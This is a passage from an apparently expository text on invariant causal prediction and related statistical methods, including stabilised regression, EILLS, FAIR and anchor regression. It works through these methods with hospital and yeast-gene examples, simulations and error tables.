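Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the parents in a linear system with normal noise if, for every variable except the target, there is an environment that intervenes on that variable alone. A do-intervention must set the variable to a value other than its usual mean. Otherwise effects can cancel, as in their example Y := X2 + X3 + N_Y with X3 := −X2 + N_3, where X2 and N_3 have the same distribution. Setting X2 to 0 in one environment and X3 to 0 in another leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the empty set passes the invariance test.

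Far fewer interventions can be enough if the coefficients are not specially chosen. The youngest parent is one that has no direct or indirect influence on any other parent. If every other parent directly affects the youngest one, intervening on it in a single environment is enough to identify all the parents with probability one. Splitting the data into more environments can only enlarge the set of identifiable parents, but it leaves fewer observations in each. Peters and colleagues therefore describe merging environments as a trade-off between identifiability and statistical power.

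Partial identification is probably the more common case. Zhang and colleagues describe a system in which X1 and X3 are the parents of Y, X2 causes X3, and Y causes X4. One environment is undisturbed, one has an intervention on X1, and one has an intervention on X2. X3 depends on X2 in the same way in all three, so X2 can stand in for X3, and both {X1, X2} and {X1, X3} are invariant. ICP can therefore return only X1. X1 is a cause of Y, but {X1} is not invariant because it omits the influence that comes through X3. In their simulations of this system, ICP and similar tests made few false discoveries but rarely returned an invariant set. An analyst who wants to predict in a new environment should therefore not simply regress on ICP's output. Choosing among the accepted sets for accuracy is a separate problem.

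### When the assumptions fail

ICP as described so far assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and its recorded parents. To see what can happen otherwise, let rainfall X0 raise soil moisture X1, which raises crop yield Y, while an unrecorded soil quality H raises both moisture and yield:

X1 := X0 + H + N_1
Y := X1 + H + N_Y

H and the noise terms have variance 1. Rainfall has variance 1 in the first region and 4 in the second. Moisture is the only recorded parent of yield, but the slope of yield on moisture is 4/3 in the first region and 7/6 in the second, so the test rejects {X1}. It accepts {X0}, because yield equals X0 + 2H + N_1 + N_Y and the terms other than X0 have the same distribution in both regions. It also accepts {X0, X1} and rejects the empty set. ICP therefore returns rainfall, an indirect cause of yield.

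Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the error can be no worse than this. If the parents fail the test but some other set passes, then there is also an invariant set containing only ancestors of the target, meaning its direct and indirect causes. With probability at least 1 − α, ICP then returns only ancestors. They also propose a version for hidden confounders, which requires the distribution of Y − Xγ to be the same in every environment for some coefficients γ but allows Y − Xγ to depend on the features. The guarantee still holds, but ordinary regression no longer finds γ, and a brute-force search over a grid of values takes time exponential in the number of features.

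If an environment acts directly on the target, the target's parents are no longer invariant. Usually no other set is either, so a sufficiently powerful test rejects every set and ICP returns no features. This avoids a false claim, but the analyst cannot tell from the empty output whether the environments were too similar or the model was wrong. The p-values can help distinguish the two, since many sets pass the test if the environments were too similar and none passes if the model was wrong.

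ICP can still return a wrong answer if two changes happen to cancel. Suppose the second hospital differs from the first only in that something there adds 2 to every patient's severity and its machine reads 1 unit too high. The regression of severity on the blood value is then (2/3)X2 at both hospitals, while every other set fails the invariance test. ICP would return the blood value, even though it is an effect of the disease. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but approximate cancellation is enough in a small sample. If direct interventions on the target are rare, the analyst can assume they occur in at most V environments and accept a set if it is invariant after some V environments are left out. Peters and colleagues suggest this but do not test it in their experiments.

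A misspecified model has much the same effect as an intervention on the target. If the true relation is a curve and the analyst fits straight lines, the best line will differ between a hospital with young patients and one with old patients, and the test will reject the true parents. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen developed nonlinear versions of ICP to avoid this. These versions call a set S invariant if Y is independent of the environment label given the features in S, which the analyst can test with flexible regressions or a general test of conditional independence. Such tests protect against misspecification but need more data to reach the same power. Kook and colleagues extended the approach to categorical, count and censored outcomes. For time series, Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters use the order of the observations instead of environment labels, and test whether the regression on a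 set stays constant over time.

If the data have no environment labels, the analyst has to split them into environments. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the splitting variable is not the target or one of its effects. If the analyst splits patients by their blood value X2, those in the high group will be sicker than those in the low group at the same exposure, and the test may reject the true parent. Clustering the patients on all their recorded data, including the diagnosis, carries the same risk.

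Peters and colleagues try a safer split on data from 4,739 American pupils, where the target is whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They divide the pupils by whether they lived more or less than 10 miles from a four-year college, since that distance was settled before the outcome. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of the 13 attributes, 1,565 pass the invariance test. Only two attributes have 90% confidence intervals that exclude zero. A high test score makes a degree more likely, and having a father without a college degree makes it less likely. Both effects are plausible, but there is no independent way to check them.

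### Simulations and the yeast experiment

Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets in each of 100 linear settings and compared ICP with several other methods at the 95% level. ICP's advantage was mainly in controlling errors. It kept the rate of false selections at or below 5%, while every other method reached rates of 40% or more. ICP was best at finding exactly the right set of parents in 23 of the 100 settings, while LiNGAM, which infers causal direction from non-normal noise, was best in 54.

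ICP's results on the yeast data can be tested against real interventions. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the samples with a deleted gene as the other. They divided the deletions into three groups and trained on two at a time, so that when ICP selected a deleted gene as a cause of another gene, the experiment that deleted it was not in the training data. They also excluded any experiment that deleted the target gene.

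A predicted pair counted as a hit if deleting the first gene moved the second gene's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. The deletion also had to visibly change the deleted gene's own activity, which did not happen in 38 of the 1,479 cases. By this standard, a random guess is right 9.2% of the time.

ICP with the residual test found eight significant pairs that Peters and colleagues could check, and six were hits. Random guessing would produce four or fewer hits in 99.9% of cases. None of the other methods provides a measure of significance, so the comparison used the top eight pairs from each. Two methods that estimate causal graphs produced two hits each, and ranking pairs by correlation produced one or two, depending on the data used.

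Six out of eight is a good result, but eight pairs are few for a data set of this size. The scoring also counts indirect effects, so a hit does not confirm that a gene is a direct parent. Two misses are more than the theory predicts, because Peters and colleagues set the level so that the chance of even one false claim would be 1% if the model were correct. They suggest that hidden variables, nonlinearity or side effects of the deletions may explain the misses, and note that a true effect could fail the scoring rule by chance.

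The results also depended on a safeguard against misspecification, which discarded a target gene unless at least one set fitted with a p-value above 0.1. With this threshold lowered to 0.01, ICP produced 21 pairs, of which only 9 were hits. This is still well above chance, but it suggests that the model is often wrong for yeast and that much of the accuracy came from discarding genes for which it fitted badly.

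### The cost of searching all subsets

With 13 features there are 8,192 sets to test, and with 30 there are more than a billion. For the 6,170 yeast genes, the number of sets has 1,858 digits. ICP can stop early if the empty set passes or if the accepted sets no longer share a feature. But if the answer is not empty, it has to go through all the sets.

To shorten the search for each yeast gene's causes, Peters and colleagues used a regression method to preselect ten candidates and tested only sets of up to three, which leaves 176 sets. If the preselection keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the guarantee weakens only from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. If it drops a parent, that parent becomes a hidden variable.

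In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show that probably no algorithm can avoid the search in the general problem. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in every environment, even when there are only two environments and the analyst knows the exact covariances in each. An algorithm that always decided this in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input, could also be used to solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

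The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem about whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Gu and colleagues convert any such formula into a pair of covariance matrices, so that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one invariant set. An efficient way to find invariant sets would therefore also solve 3SAT efficiently.

More data would not help, because the exact covariances are already known. The problem is still hard when the environments differ enough to identify the largest useful invariant set, and also when invariance requires the whole conditional distribution to stay the same, as in ICP. Gu and colleagues contrast this with sparse regression, where finding the best small set of features is also hard but an efficient approximation, the lasso, still predicts reasonably well. For invariance, they argue, no efficient algorithm can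 guarantee even a reasonable prediction error in general. This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary data may be much easier than covariances built to encode a logic puzzle. Gu and colleagues also propose a method that examines only small sets and recovers the causal coefficients under additional conditions on the relationships between variables.

Zhang and colleagues instead keep the exact problem and try to solve it more efficiently. They score each set by how much its regression coefficients and residual variances differ between environments, so an invariant set has a score of zero. A feature belongs to ICP's output only if no invariant set leaves it out. For each feature, they therefore find the lowest score among the sets that exclude it, following an idea of Martinet, Strzalkowski and Engelhardt. If even this score is too large to be due to chance, the feature must be a parent.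 For p features, this replaces 2^p tests with p optimisation problems.

Each of these is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable of 0 or 1 records whether each feature is in the set. If the solver temporarily allows fractions, the problem becomes convex and easy to solve, and its solution gives a lower bound on the score of every set in a family. When this bound is above the lowest score found so far, the solver can discard the family without examining its members. It can also stop early and report how far its answer could be from the best one. In the worst case the search still takes exponential time, as expected from the hardness result. The threshold for "too large to be due to chance" comes from a bootstrap, which is valid only as the samples grow while the number of features stays fixed.

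Their main comparison with ICP uses systems with 10 features, of which four or five are parents, and 500 observations per environment. Over 200 trials, all the methods kept false discoveries below the 5% target, and the new tests consistently found more of the parents than ICP. At this size, the new tests took about as long to run as ICP.

Zhang and colleagues also use the score to estimate the full set of parents when the environments are varied enough to identify it. In simulations with 20 variables, the solver found the provably best set in every trial, but its running time rises quickly with the number of features. For larger problems they use a heuristic that adds or removes one feature at a time and does not guarantee the best set. The heuristic recovered the parents much more accurately than its competitors as the number of features grew. Part of this advantage comes from the design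 of the comparison. They had to limit ICP to 10 preselected features to make it feasible, and with 30 or more features there were more than 10 parents, so ICP could not have found them all.

The real data come from a light tunnel, a computer-controlled device with a lamp, two rotating polarisers and several sensors. The tunnel's causal structure is known, and the target is an infrared reading with 5 parents among 11 recorded features. The heuristic had the best balance of correct and false selections once enough environments were available, even though the method is linear and the polarisers affect the reading nonlinearly. The version that tests each feature found fewer parents but made fewer false discoveries, and it still did better overall than ICP. A neural-network method designed for nonlinear relations found no parents after more than 1,000 seconds of computation, possibly because its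 optimisation had not converged.

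## Choosing an invariant feature set for prediction

ICP is designed to avoid naming false causes, but its output is often a poor basis for prediction because few features remain when many sets pass the test. If all the training environments have the same distribution, ICP returns no features, and a forecaster relying on it would predict the average of the target for everyone. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) give this example in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* and write that ICP performs "very badly" at prediction, for which it was not designed.

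For prediction, one good accepted feature set is enough, and the obvious choice is the one with the smallest error. However, that set may have been accepted only because one of its features happened not to change during training.

### A stable effect of the target

Suppose the two hospitals in the disease example also record X3, a symptom score that rises with severity and that both hospitals measure in the same way:

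X1 has mean 0, with variance 1 at one hospital and 4 at the other
Y := X1 + N_Y
X2 := Y + N_2 + A
X3 := Y + N_3

The noise terms are independent with variance 1, and the offset A of the blood value X2 is again +1 at one hospital and −1 at the other. With unlimited data, exactly two sets pass the invariance test, {X1} and {X1, X3}. ICP returns {X1}, and regression on X1 has error 1. The best predictor from {X1, X3} is (X1 + X3)/2. Its residual is (N_Y − N_3)/2, so its error is 1/2 at both hospitals.

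If a later hospital uses a different symptom questionnaire that shifts X3 by d, the error of (X1 + X3)/2 becomes 1/2 + d²/4, while the error of X1 alone stays at 1. Adding X3 therefore increases the error once |d| exceeds √2, or about 1.41. The table also includes pooled least squares on all three features, which gives 0.4·X1 + 0.2·X2 + 0.4·X3. In the last three rows, only the named feature has an offset.

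| Environment | X1 alone | (X1 + X3)/2 | Pooled least squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two training hospitals | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| X2 shifted by 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| X3 shifted by 1.41 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| X3 shifted by 5 | 1 | 6.75 | 4.36 |

Dropping X2 protects the forecaster against further changes in the blood value. But it also moves weight onto X3, so if X3 shifts instead, the invariant set does worse than pooled least squares.

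A feature can therefore be stable across the observed environments without being causal. The relation between X1 and Y holds under any intervention that leaves Y's own assignment unchanged. The relation between Y and the pair X1 and X3 has held so far because no intervention has changed how X3 is generated. The data from the two hospitals look the same in either case, so we cannot tell from them which kind of stability a feature has.

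### Taking the most accurate set that passes

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues search directly for the most accurate invariant set. They apply a residual test like ICP's to every set of features and, among the sets that pass, keep the one with the lowest validation error. The significance level δ balances accuracy against caution. A higher δ makes the test stricter, while at δ = 0 every set passes and the method normally selects all the features, as pooled least squares does.

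The method assumes that some set S* is invariant across the training environments and the new environment, and that the target Y depends linearly on the features in S*. Under these assumptions, regression on S* has the smallest worst-case risk over all test distributions that preserve the relation between Y and the features in S*. The proof takes any such distribution and replaces the other features with noise independent of everything else. The new distribution still belongs to the class, and under it no predictor has lower risk than the one that uses S* alone. Any other predictor therefore has a worst-case risk at least as high.

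In the hospital example, this theorem applies to both accepted sets, but the class of test distributions includes shifts in X3 for {X1} and not for {X1, X3}. The forecaster therefore cannot use the theorem to choose between the two sets.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors. In their model, an extra feature Z equals γY plus noise, and each environment draws its own γ from a distribution with mean zero. Regression on the causes then has an average error over new environments no higher than that of pooled least squares. If the mean of γ is not zero, regression on the causes has the lower average error only when γ varies enough. This advantage depends on having too few training environments for the values of γ to average out. With very many environments drawn in the same way, pooled least squares approaches the lowest average error of any linear predictor.

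In simulations with six features, three of them causes, the search beat pooled least squares for every number of training environments tested. With more than five environments, it did as well as regression on the true causes. In another version, only some of the non-causal features changed across the training environments. The search usually excluded those features and kept the other non-causal features, as it would keep X3.

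Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested their method on real data from the yeast experiments on which Peters and colleagues had tried ICP. For each target gene, they used the lasso to select ten predictor genes. They then held out the experiment that deleted one of these predictors, trained on the remaining data and predicted the target's activity in the held-out experiment. Pooled least squares predicted well in the 39 cases where the deleted gene was a cause of the target. In the other 269 cases, it made severe errors more often than regression on the invariant set did. Overall, the method performed about as well as a regression that used prior knowledge of which predictors were reliable.

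This is encouraging, but it does not show how often a typical user would benefit, because they chose the 269 cases to be difficult by requiring a strong correlation between the deleted gene and the target. On a standard data set about schools, the method did as well as pooled least squares. They think this may be because the schools do not differ much.

### Stabilised regression and the stable blanket

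If the causal graph is known, we can work out which set the search should find. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams et al., 2019) starts from the Markov blanket of the target, which contains its parents, its children (the features it directly affects) and the children's other parents. Given these features, no other feature adds information about the target, so the Markov blanket is the best set for prediction within a single distribution.

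If the environments act directly on a child of the target, the stable blanket excludes that child and everything it influences. The stable blanket is the smallest set of the remaining features that makes the other remaining features redundant. It consists of the target's parents, its remaining children and the parents of those children. In the hospital example, the Markov blanket is {X1, X2, X3} and the stable blanket is {X1, X3}. If the environments act on no feature, the two blankets are the same. If they act on every feature, the stable blanket contains only the target's parents.

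Pfister and colleagues prove that the conditional mean of the target given the stable blanket is the same in every environment of their class, and that no other set with this property gives a smaller average error. They assume that the graph has no cycles and that interventions do not act directly on the target. Interventions may have any strength, but the list of variables they act on is fixed.

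In practice the graph is unknown, so their method, stabilised regression, estimates the best sets from data:

1. Fit a regression for each set of features, and test whether the relation is the same in every training environment.
2. Discard the sets that fail, and find the most accurate of the rest.
3. Keep every set whose error is close to the best, with a cutoff from a bootstrap.
4. Average the predictions from these sets with equal weights.

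The method averages over feature sets because limited data are often not enough to identify one best set. Searching all the sets becomes infeasible beyond about 15 features. For larger problems, Pfister and colleagues first screen out weak predictors and then sample sets at random. They found that about 1,000 sets were often enough.

Strong differences between the training environments reduce the need for such a method. If the offset A has variance v across the hospitals, pooled least squares gives X2 a weight of 1/(3 + 2v), which is 0.2 for offsets of ±1 and about 0.005 for offsets of ±10. Pfister and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear systems, the weights of features outside the stable blanket shrink to zero as the interventions grow. Explicit selection therefore helps most when future shifts are stronger than those in the training data.

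They simulated this situation with 1,000 random linear systems, drawing shifts between −1 and 1 for training and between −10 and 10 for testing. In 542 systems the stable blanket was the same as the Markov blanket, and most methods performed about equally well. In the other 458, stabilised regression predicted best. An instrumental-variable method also generalised but had larger errors. The test environments shifted the same variables as the training environments, only over a wider range, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when a feature like X3 first shifts after training.

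Pfister and colleagues also use the method to generate hypotheses about genes, with data from the livers of mice on low-fat and high-fat diets. They run it with and without the stability test to separate genes whose relation to a target gene holds under both diets from genes whose relation changes. These unstable features can interest biologists even though they should be avoided for prediction.

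### Penalties in place of tests

A test either accepts or rejects a set. Another approach is to add a penalty for departures from invariance to the prediction error and minimise the sum. Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, do this for linear models. Their method, known as EILLS, minimises

Σₑ wₑ E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²] + γ Σⱼ Σₑ wₑ (E[Xⱼᵉ(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)])²,

where the wₑ are weights for the environments, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum over j includes only features with a non-zero coefficient.

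The first term is the pooled squared error. The second is a penalty based on the fact that a least-squares fit leaves a residual uncorrelated with every feature in the fit. In pooled data, this can happen because positive and negative correlations from different environments cancel. In the example from Zhang and colleagues where the residual test fails, the covariance between X2 and the residual is −1.5 in one environment and +1.5 in the other. The penalty squares each covariance before adding them, so they can't cancel.

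The penalty must apply only to features in the fit. In the hospital example, the causal predictor leaves the residual N_Y, which is correlated with X2 and X3 because both are effects of Y. A penalty on all the features would therefore count against the causal predictor. But restricting the penalty to the selected features turns the minimisation into a search over feature sets, and Zhang and colleagues note that an exact solution requires checking every set.

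EILLS assumes that the mean of Y given the causal features is the same linear function in every environment. Unlike ICP, it allows the rest of the noise distribution to differ. With enough data, EILLS is guaranteed to remove features correlated with the causal noise and keep the true causes, provided that any set containing such a feature has different regression coefficients in different environments. X3 violates this condition, since {X1, X3} has the same coefficients at both hospitals. EILLS would select X3 along with X1, because adding X3 lowers the error and the penalty stays at zero.

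In a simulation that met the conditions, pooled least squares estimated the coefficients with a squared error that stayed near 4 however large the sample. EILLS had a squared error of about 0.1 at a sample size of 200. Anchor regression, which protects against shifts of limited size, gave coefficients close to those of pooled least squares. This comparison measures how well each method recovers the causal coefficients, which is not the aim of anchor regression.

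*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) extends the idea to relations of unknown shape. The method, focused adversarial invariance regularisation (FAIR), trains a neural network g to predict the target from a selected set of features S. For each environment, an opposing network fₑ gets the same features and tries to predict what g leaves unexplained there. Up to the scaling of γ, the objective is

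min over g and S, max over the fₑ of Σₑ wₑ E[(Yᵉ − g)²] + γ Σₑ wₑ E[2(Yᵉ − g)fₑ − fₑ²].

The best fₑ is the average residual of g in environment e, given the selected features. The penalty is then the mean square of this average, which is zero only if g is the best predictor from S in every environment.

In the hospital example with linear predictors, pooled least squares on X1 and X2 has error 2/3, whereas a separate fit at each hospital has error 1/2. The opposing networks can recover this difference of 1/6, so the objective is 2/3 + γ/6. For X1 alone, there is no difference to recover and the objective is 1. The method therefore chooses X1 alone when γ exceeds 2 and also keeps X2, the blood value, when γ is smaller.

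FAIR assumes only that the conditional mean of the target given some unknown set of features is the same in every environment. If the environments differ enough, the selected features provably match the causal mechanism. With less variation, the guarantee weakens to "pragmatic causality", which is close to Bühlmann's diluted causality. FAIR would keep X3 for the same reason as EILLS does, because the observed environments don't include the shift that would rule X3 out, and a more flexible model doesn't change that.

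These methods all require the outcome for every training case. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (Jia and Bradic, 2026) adapts EILLS to environments where many outcomes are missing. Filling the gaps with a model's predictions and treating them as real data would be risky. A model that overestimates severity at only one hospital makes a stable relation appear to change, while one that applies the same formula at both hospitals can hide a real change.

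Jia and Bradic therefore use the cases with known outcomes to estimate the error from the filled-in values and correct the objective for it. The correction requires labelled and unlabelled cases in an environment to have the same distribution, so it would fail if, for example, doctors confirmed the diagnosis only in severe cases. Jia and Bradic prove finite-sample error bounds that depend on the share of missing outcomes and the bias of the prediction model. On bicycle-rental counts, the method reduced prediction error even with a biased model, as long as the bias was not too large.

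### Why passing a test in training is not enough

The main objection to all these methods is that a relation can be constant in a few training environments and change in the next one. Accepting a set by mistake also does more harm here than in ICP, where it can only shrink the output. A method that picks the most accurate accepted set may then use that set for every prediction.

Small samples make this more likely. Suppose the two training hospitals measured X3 with offsets of +0.1 and −0.1. A t-test at the 5% level would need about 800 patients per hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the residuals of the regression on X1 and X3. With fewer patients, the set {X1, X3} would often pass the test, and the search would select it because it halves the error. Offsets this small do little harm themselves, but they show that the measurement of X3 can shift between hospitals,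 and the forecaster would miss this.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues answer the objection by assuming that the chosen set is invariant in the new environment, which they acknowledge training data cannot test. In their view, no useful statement about domain generalisation is possible without some assumption of this kind. They also suggest the more cautious option of reporting the predictions from all the accepted sets. In the hospital example, these predictions are X1 and (X1 + X3)/2. If the set that remains invariant is among those accepted, one of the predictions comes from it.

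Pfister and colleagues set more specific conditions. New environments may act only on variables that interventions could already affect during training, and every influence that destabilises a relation must have produced a visible difference between the training environments. A hospital that is the first to change the symptom questionnaire violates these conditions. The forecaster can therefore ask people who know the hospitals which measurements are likely to change. If blood analysers vary but every hospital has to use the same questionnaire, {X1, X3} is a reasonable choice.

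EILLS and FAIR can avoid the problem if the training environments are varied enough to rule out every non-causal feature. The remaining features are then stable as long as the target's own mechanism does not change. Zhang and colleagues warn that without this variation, such methods may select non-causal features and may not recover even some of the true parents. But more variation can make the final predictor less accurate. If a third training hospital had shifted X3, all these methods would drop it given enough data. This would protect the predictor against further shifts in X3, but raise its error from 1/2 to 1.

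The new hospital's features provide a partial check before any outcomes are known. If X3 shifts by d, the average of X3 − X1 changes from 0 to d, a change that is easy to see when d is 5. But the average also changes to d if something at the new hospital adds d to the severity of every patient's disease. In that case, the error of (X1 + X3)/2 is 1/2 + d²/4 and the error of X1 alone is 1 + d², so dropping X3 would be a mistake. Telling the two cases apart requires an assumption about which mechanism stayed the same.

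### Partial invariance when the target's mechanism changes

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, make such an assumption to handle changes in the target's own mechanism. Their method needs unlabelled features from the new environment, so it solves an easier problem than prediction in a completely unknown environment. They split the relation between target and features into two parts rather than requiring all of it to stay constant. The labelled training data can supply the first part, which depends on the class label but not on the environment, and the new features are enough to estimate the second, which depends only on the environment.

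For example, take patients with the same exposure. Suppose a blood value averages 10 in those who have a disease and 4 in those who don't, at every hospital. The proportion of patients with the disease can differ between hospitals for unknown reasons. If the average blood value at a new hospital is 7, the proportion p must satisfy

10p + 4(1 − p) = 7,

so p = 1/2. At a hospital where the average is 5.2, p is 0.2. The forecaster can find these probabilities without seeing a single diagnosis, even though the relation between exposure and disease has changed. The method repeats the calculation at each exposure level and predicts the more probable class.

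This works because the blood value is an effect of the disease and responds to it the same way everywhere. If the new hospital's machine reads 0.6 too high, the average becomes 7.6 and the estimate of p rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The forecaster could not distinguish this error from a real increase in the disease.

With L > 2 classes, the method requires L − 1 children of the target whose mechanisms never change, or else an assumption about the form of the class probabilities. The features it conditions on must include the other parents of these children and exclude effects of the target. A hidden confounder between the target and its parents is harmless unless it also influences one of the chosen children.

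Goddard and Xiang choose features by minimising an estimate of the error in the new environment plus a penalty for differences between the training environments in how the label's children respond to it. Their bound on the test error includes a term for how much this response differs between a training environment and the new one. Measuring that difference would require labels from the new environment, so the penalty covers only differences among the training environments. In experiments on simulated data and the light tunnel, the method consistently beat the standard and invariance-based methods they compared it with, including when interventions changed the target's mechanism.

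## Anchor regression: protection against shifts of bounded size

In the confounded system of Z1 and Z3, a slope of 2.25 predicted better under moderate shifts than either the regression slope of 3.5 or the causal slope of 1. Finding that slope required knowing the full SEM, which analysts rarely do. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed anchor regression to estimate such intermediate coefficients from data. The training data must include an anchor variable, such as a hospital label, a date or a measured quantity, but the forecaster does not need to know its value in the new environment. Anchor regression keeps all the features instead of selecting among them, and sets their weights according to how large a shift the analyst wants to guard against.

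### The model and the objective

The guarantees assume a linear model,

(X, Y, H) := B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA,

where X is the vector of features, Y the target, H the hidden variables and A the anchors. The matrix B holds the effects of X, Y and H on each other, and M holds the effects of the anchors on them. The noise ε is independent of A, and all variables have mean zero, which the analyst arranges by subtracting averages.

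The anchors A may act on the features, the target and the hidden confounders in any combination. This assumption is much weaker than those behind ICP and instrumental variables, and it suits a broad label such as a hospital, which could affect almost anything. The only restriction is that none of the other variables may affect A. Even with one feature, one hidden variable and one anchor, the model covers 512 causal graphs, some with feedback loops.

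For any coefficients b, a linear regression on the anchors can predict part of the residual Y − X·b. Call this part P_A(Y − X·b). Anchor regression minimises

E[((I − P_A)(Y − X·b))²] + γ·E[(P_A(Y − X·b))²],

where I leaves the residual as it is, so that I − P_A gives the part the anchors do not explain. If the anchor is a hospital label, the explained part is the average residual at the patient's hospital, and the unexplained part is the scatter of patients around that average. A large γ therefore penalises predictors that are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another.

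At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the solution is pooled least squares. At γ = 0, differences between hospital averages do not count, so the solution is the same as in a regression with a separate intercept for each hospital, which statisticians call partialling out the anchor. As γ grows without limit, the average residual must be zero at every hospital, if any b can achieve this. If several can, the method picks the one with the smallest mean squared error. If only one can, it is the two-stage least squares estimate that economists use with instrumental variables.

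Penalties in regression usually compensate for a small sample, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that the anchor regression penalty is useful even with unlimited data, because least squares can fit the particular mix of training environments too closely.

The computation needs only standard software. The analyst splits each variable into its hospital average and the deviation from that average, multiplies the average by √γ, adds the two parts and runs ordinary least squares on the result. At γ = 9, a patient with a blood value of 1.4 at a hospital where the average is 1 gets the value 0.4 + 3 = 3.4. The transformation triples the differences between hospital averages and leaves the differences between patients in the same hospital unchanged. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificial data from stronger interventions. The usual standard errors and p-values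 from this regression are not valid.

With more features than observations, the analyst can run the lasso on the transformed data instead. For this version, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the excess worst-case risk shrinks in proportion to

s(log d + log k)/n_min,

where s is the number of features with non-zero coefficients, d the number of features, k the number of environments and n_min the size of the smallest environment. The bound for an ordinary lasso is similar but has the total sample size in the denominator. One very small hospital can therefore weaken the guarantee considerably.

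### Why the penalty equals a worst case

The main theorem states that the penalised training risk of any b is exactly its largest risk over a class of shifts. The proof is short. Solving the model for (X, Y, H) gives (I − B)⁻¹(ε + MA), so each variable is a linear combination of noise and anchor terms. The residual is a linear combination of these variables, and for each b there is a vector w such that

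Y − X·b = w·ε + w·MA.

The first term is independent of the anchors and the second is a linear function of them, so these are the unexplained and explained parts. The penalised training risk is therefore

E[(w·ε)²] + γ·E[(w·MA)²].

In a new environment, a shift v takes the place of MA. It can be fixed or random, but it must be uncorrelated with the noise. The residual becomes w·ε + w·v, the cross term averages to zero, and the risk is

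E[(w·ε)²] + E[(w·v)²].

Now let the class C_γ contain every shift v for which E[(u·v)²] ≤ γ·E[(u·MA)²], whatever the vector u. Taking u = w shows that no shift in the class can push the risk above the penalised training risk. The shift v = √γ·MA, which makes every training shift √γ times as large, reaches that value exactly. Hence

max over v in C_γ of E_v[(Y − X·b)²] = E[((I − P_A)(Y − X·b))²] + γ·E[(P_A(Y − X·b))²].

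The analyst can estimate the right-hand side from training data without knowing B, M or the hidden variables. The two sides are equal for every b, so the b that minimises one also minimises the other.

The class limits the direction of the shifts as well as their size. If the anchors never moved a variable in training, the class contains no shift of that variable on its own. If they moved two variables together, new shifts must move them in the same proportion. In the earlier example, a hospital's funding raised the number of nurses by one unit and directly improved recovery by half a unit. Anchor regression protects predictions for hospitals that are much richer or poorer, but not for one that hires more nurses with no extra funding.

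### The two hospitals with a limited shift

In the disease example with two features, the exposure X1 has variance 1, severity is Y := X1 + N_Y, and the blood value is X2 := Y + N_2 + A, with A = +1 at one hospital and −1 at the other. For coefficients b1 and b2, the residual is

(1 − b1 − b2)X1 + (1 − b2)N_Y − b2·N_2 − b2·A.

Only the last term depends on the anchor, so the objective is

(1 − b1 − b2)² + (1 − b2)² + b2² + γ·b2².

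The first term vanishes when b1 = 1 − b2, and minimising the rest gives b2 = 1/(2 + γ). The weight on the blood value is 1/2 when γ = 0, 1/3 for pooled least squares and 1/11 when γ = 9, and it approaches zero as γ grows. At a hospital with offset d, the error is

((1 + γ)² + 1 + d²)/(2 + γ)².

| Offset d | γ = 0 | γ = 1 (pooled least squares) | γ = 9 | X1 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1 |
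| 1 (training) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1.56 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.75 | 3.33 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 10 | 25.50 | 11.67 | 1.66 | 1 |

Since the training offsets have mean square 1, anchor regression with γ = 9 protects against offsets up to 3. Its worst-case error over that range is 0.91, compared with 1.56 for pooled least squares and 1 for the causal predictor. If nothing changes, however, its error is 0.84, compared with 0.67 for pooled least squares.

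Misjudging the size of the shift does limited harm in this example. The predictor with γ = 9 still has a lower error than the causal one for offsets up to √20, or about 4.5. At an offset of 10, its error is 1.66, compared with 11.67 for pooled least squares. For general γ, the break-even point with the causal predictor is √(2 + 2γ), which is always more than 1.4 times the largest offset the guarantee covers.

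The strength γ scales the average squared shift in training, not the largest. Suppose that nine out of ten equally large hospitals have the same machine and the tenth has one that reads 3 units too high. After centring, the nine have an offset of −0.3 and the tenth has an offset of 2.7, so the mean squared offset is 0.81. With γ = 1, the guarantee covers offsets only up to 0.9, which excludes the tenth hospital even though it supplied training data. Covering it requires γ = 9.

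Like the methods that choose an invariant set, anchor regression cannot identify an unreliable predictor that did not shift in training. If the hospitals also record the symptom score X3, which was stable in training, raising γ from 1 to 9 lowers the weight on X2 from 0.2 to 0.05 and raises the weight on X3 from 0.4 to 0.48. As γ grows without bound, the predictor approaches (X1 + X3)/2, which is also the predictor from the most accurate invariant set. Anchor regression also protects only against shifts that appear as differences in averages. If hospitals differ only in how much a variable varies, the explained part is zero for every b and γ has no effect, so other methods are needed.

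### Choosing gamma

An analyst who knows something about the size of future shifts can set γ directly. If future shifts might be three times as large as a typical training shift, γ should be 9. Without such knowledge, the analyst can choose γ by holding out environments or by using a quantile of the error.

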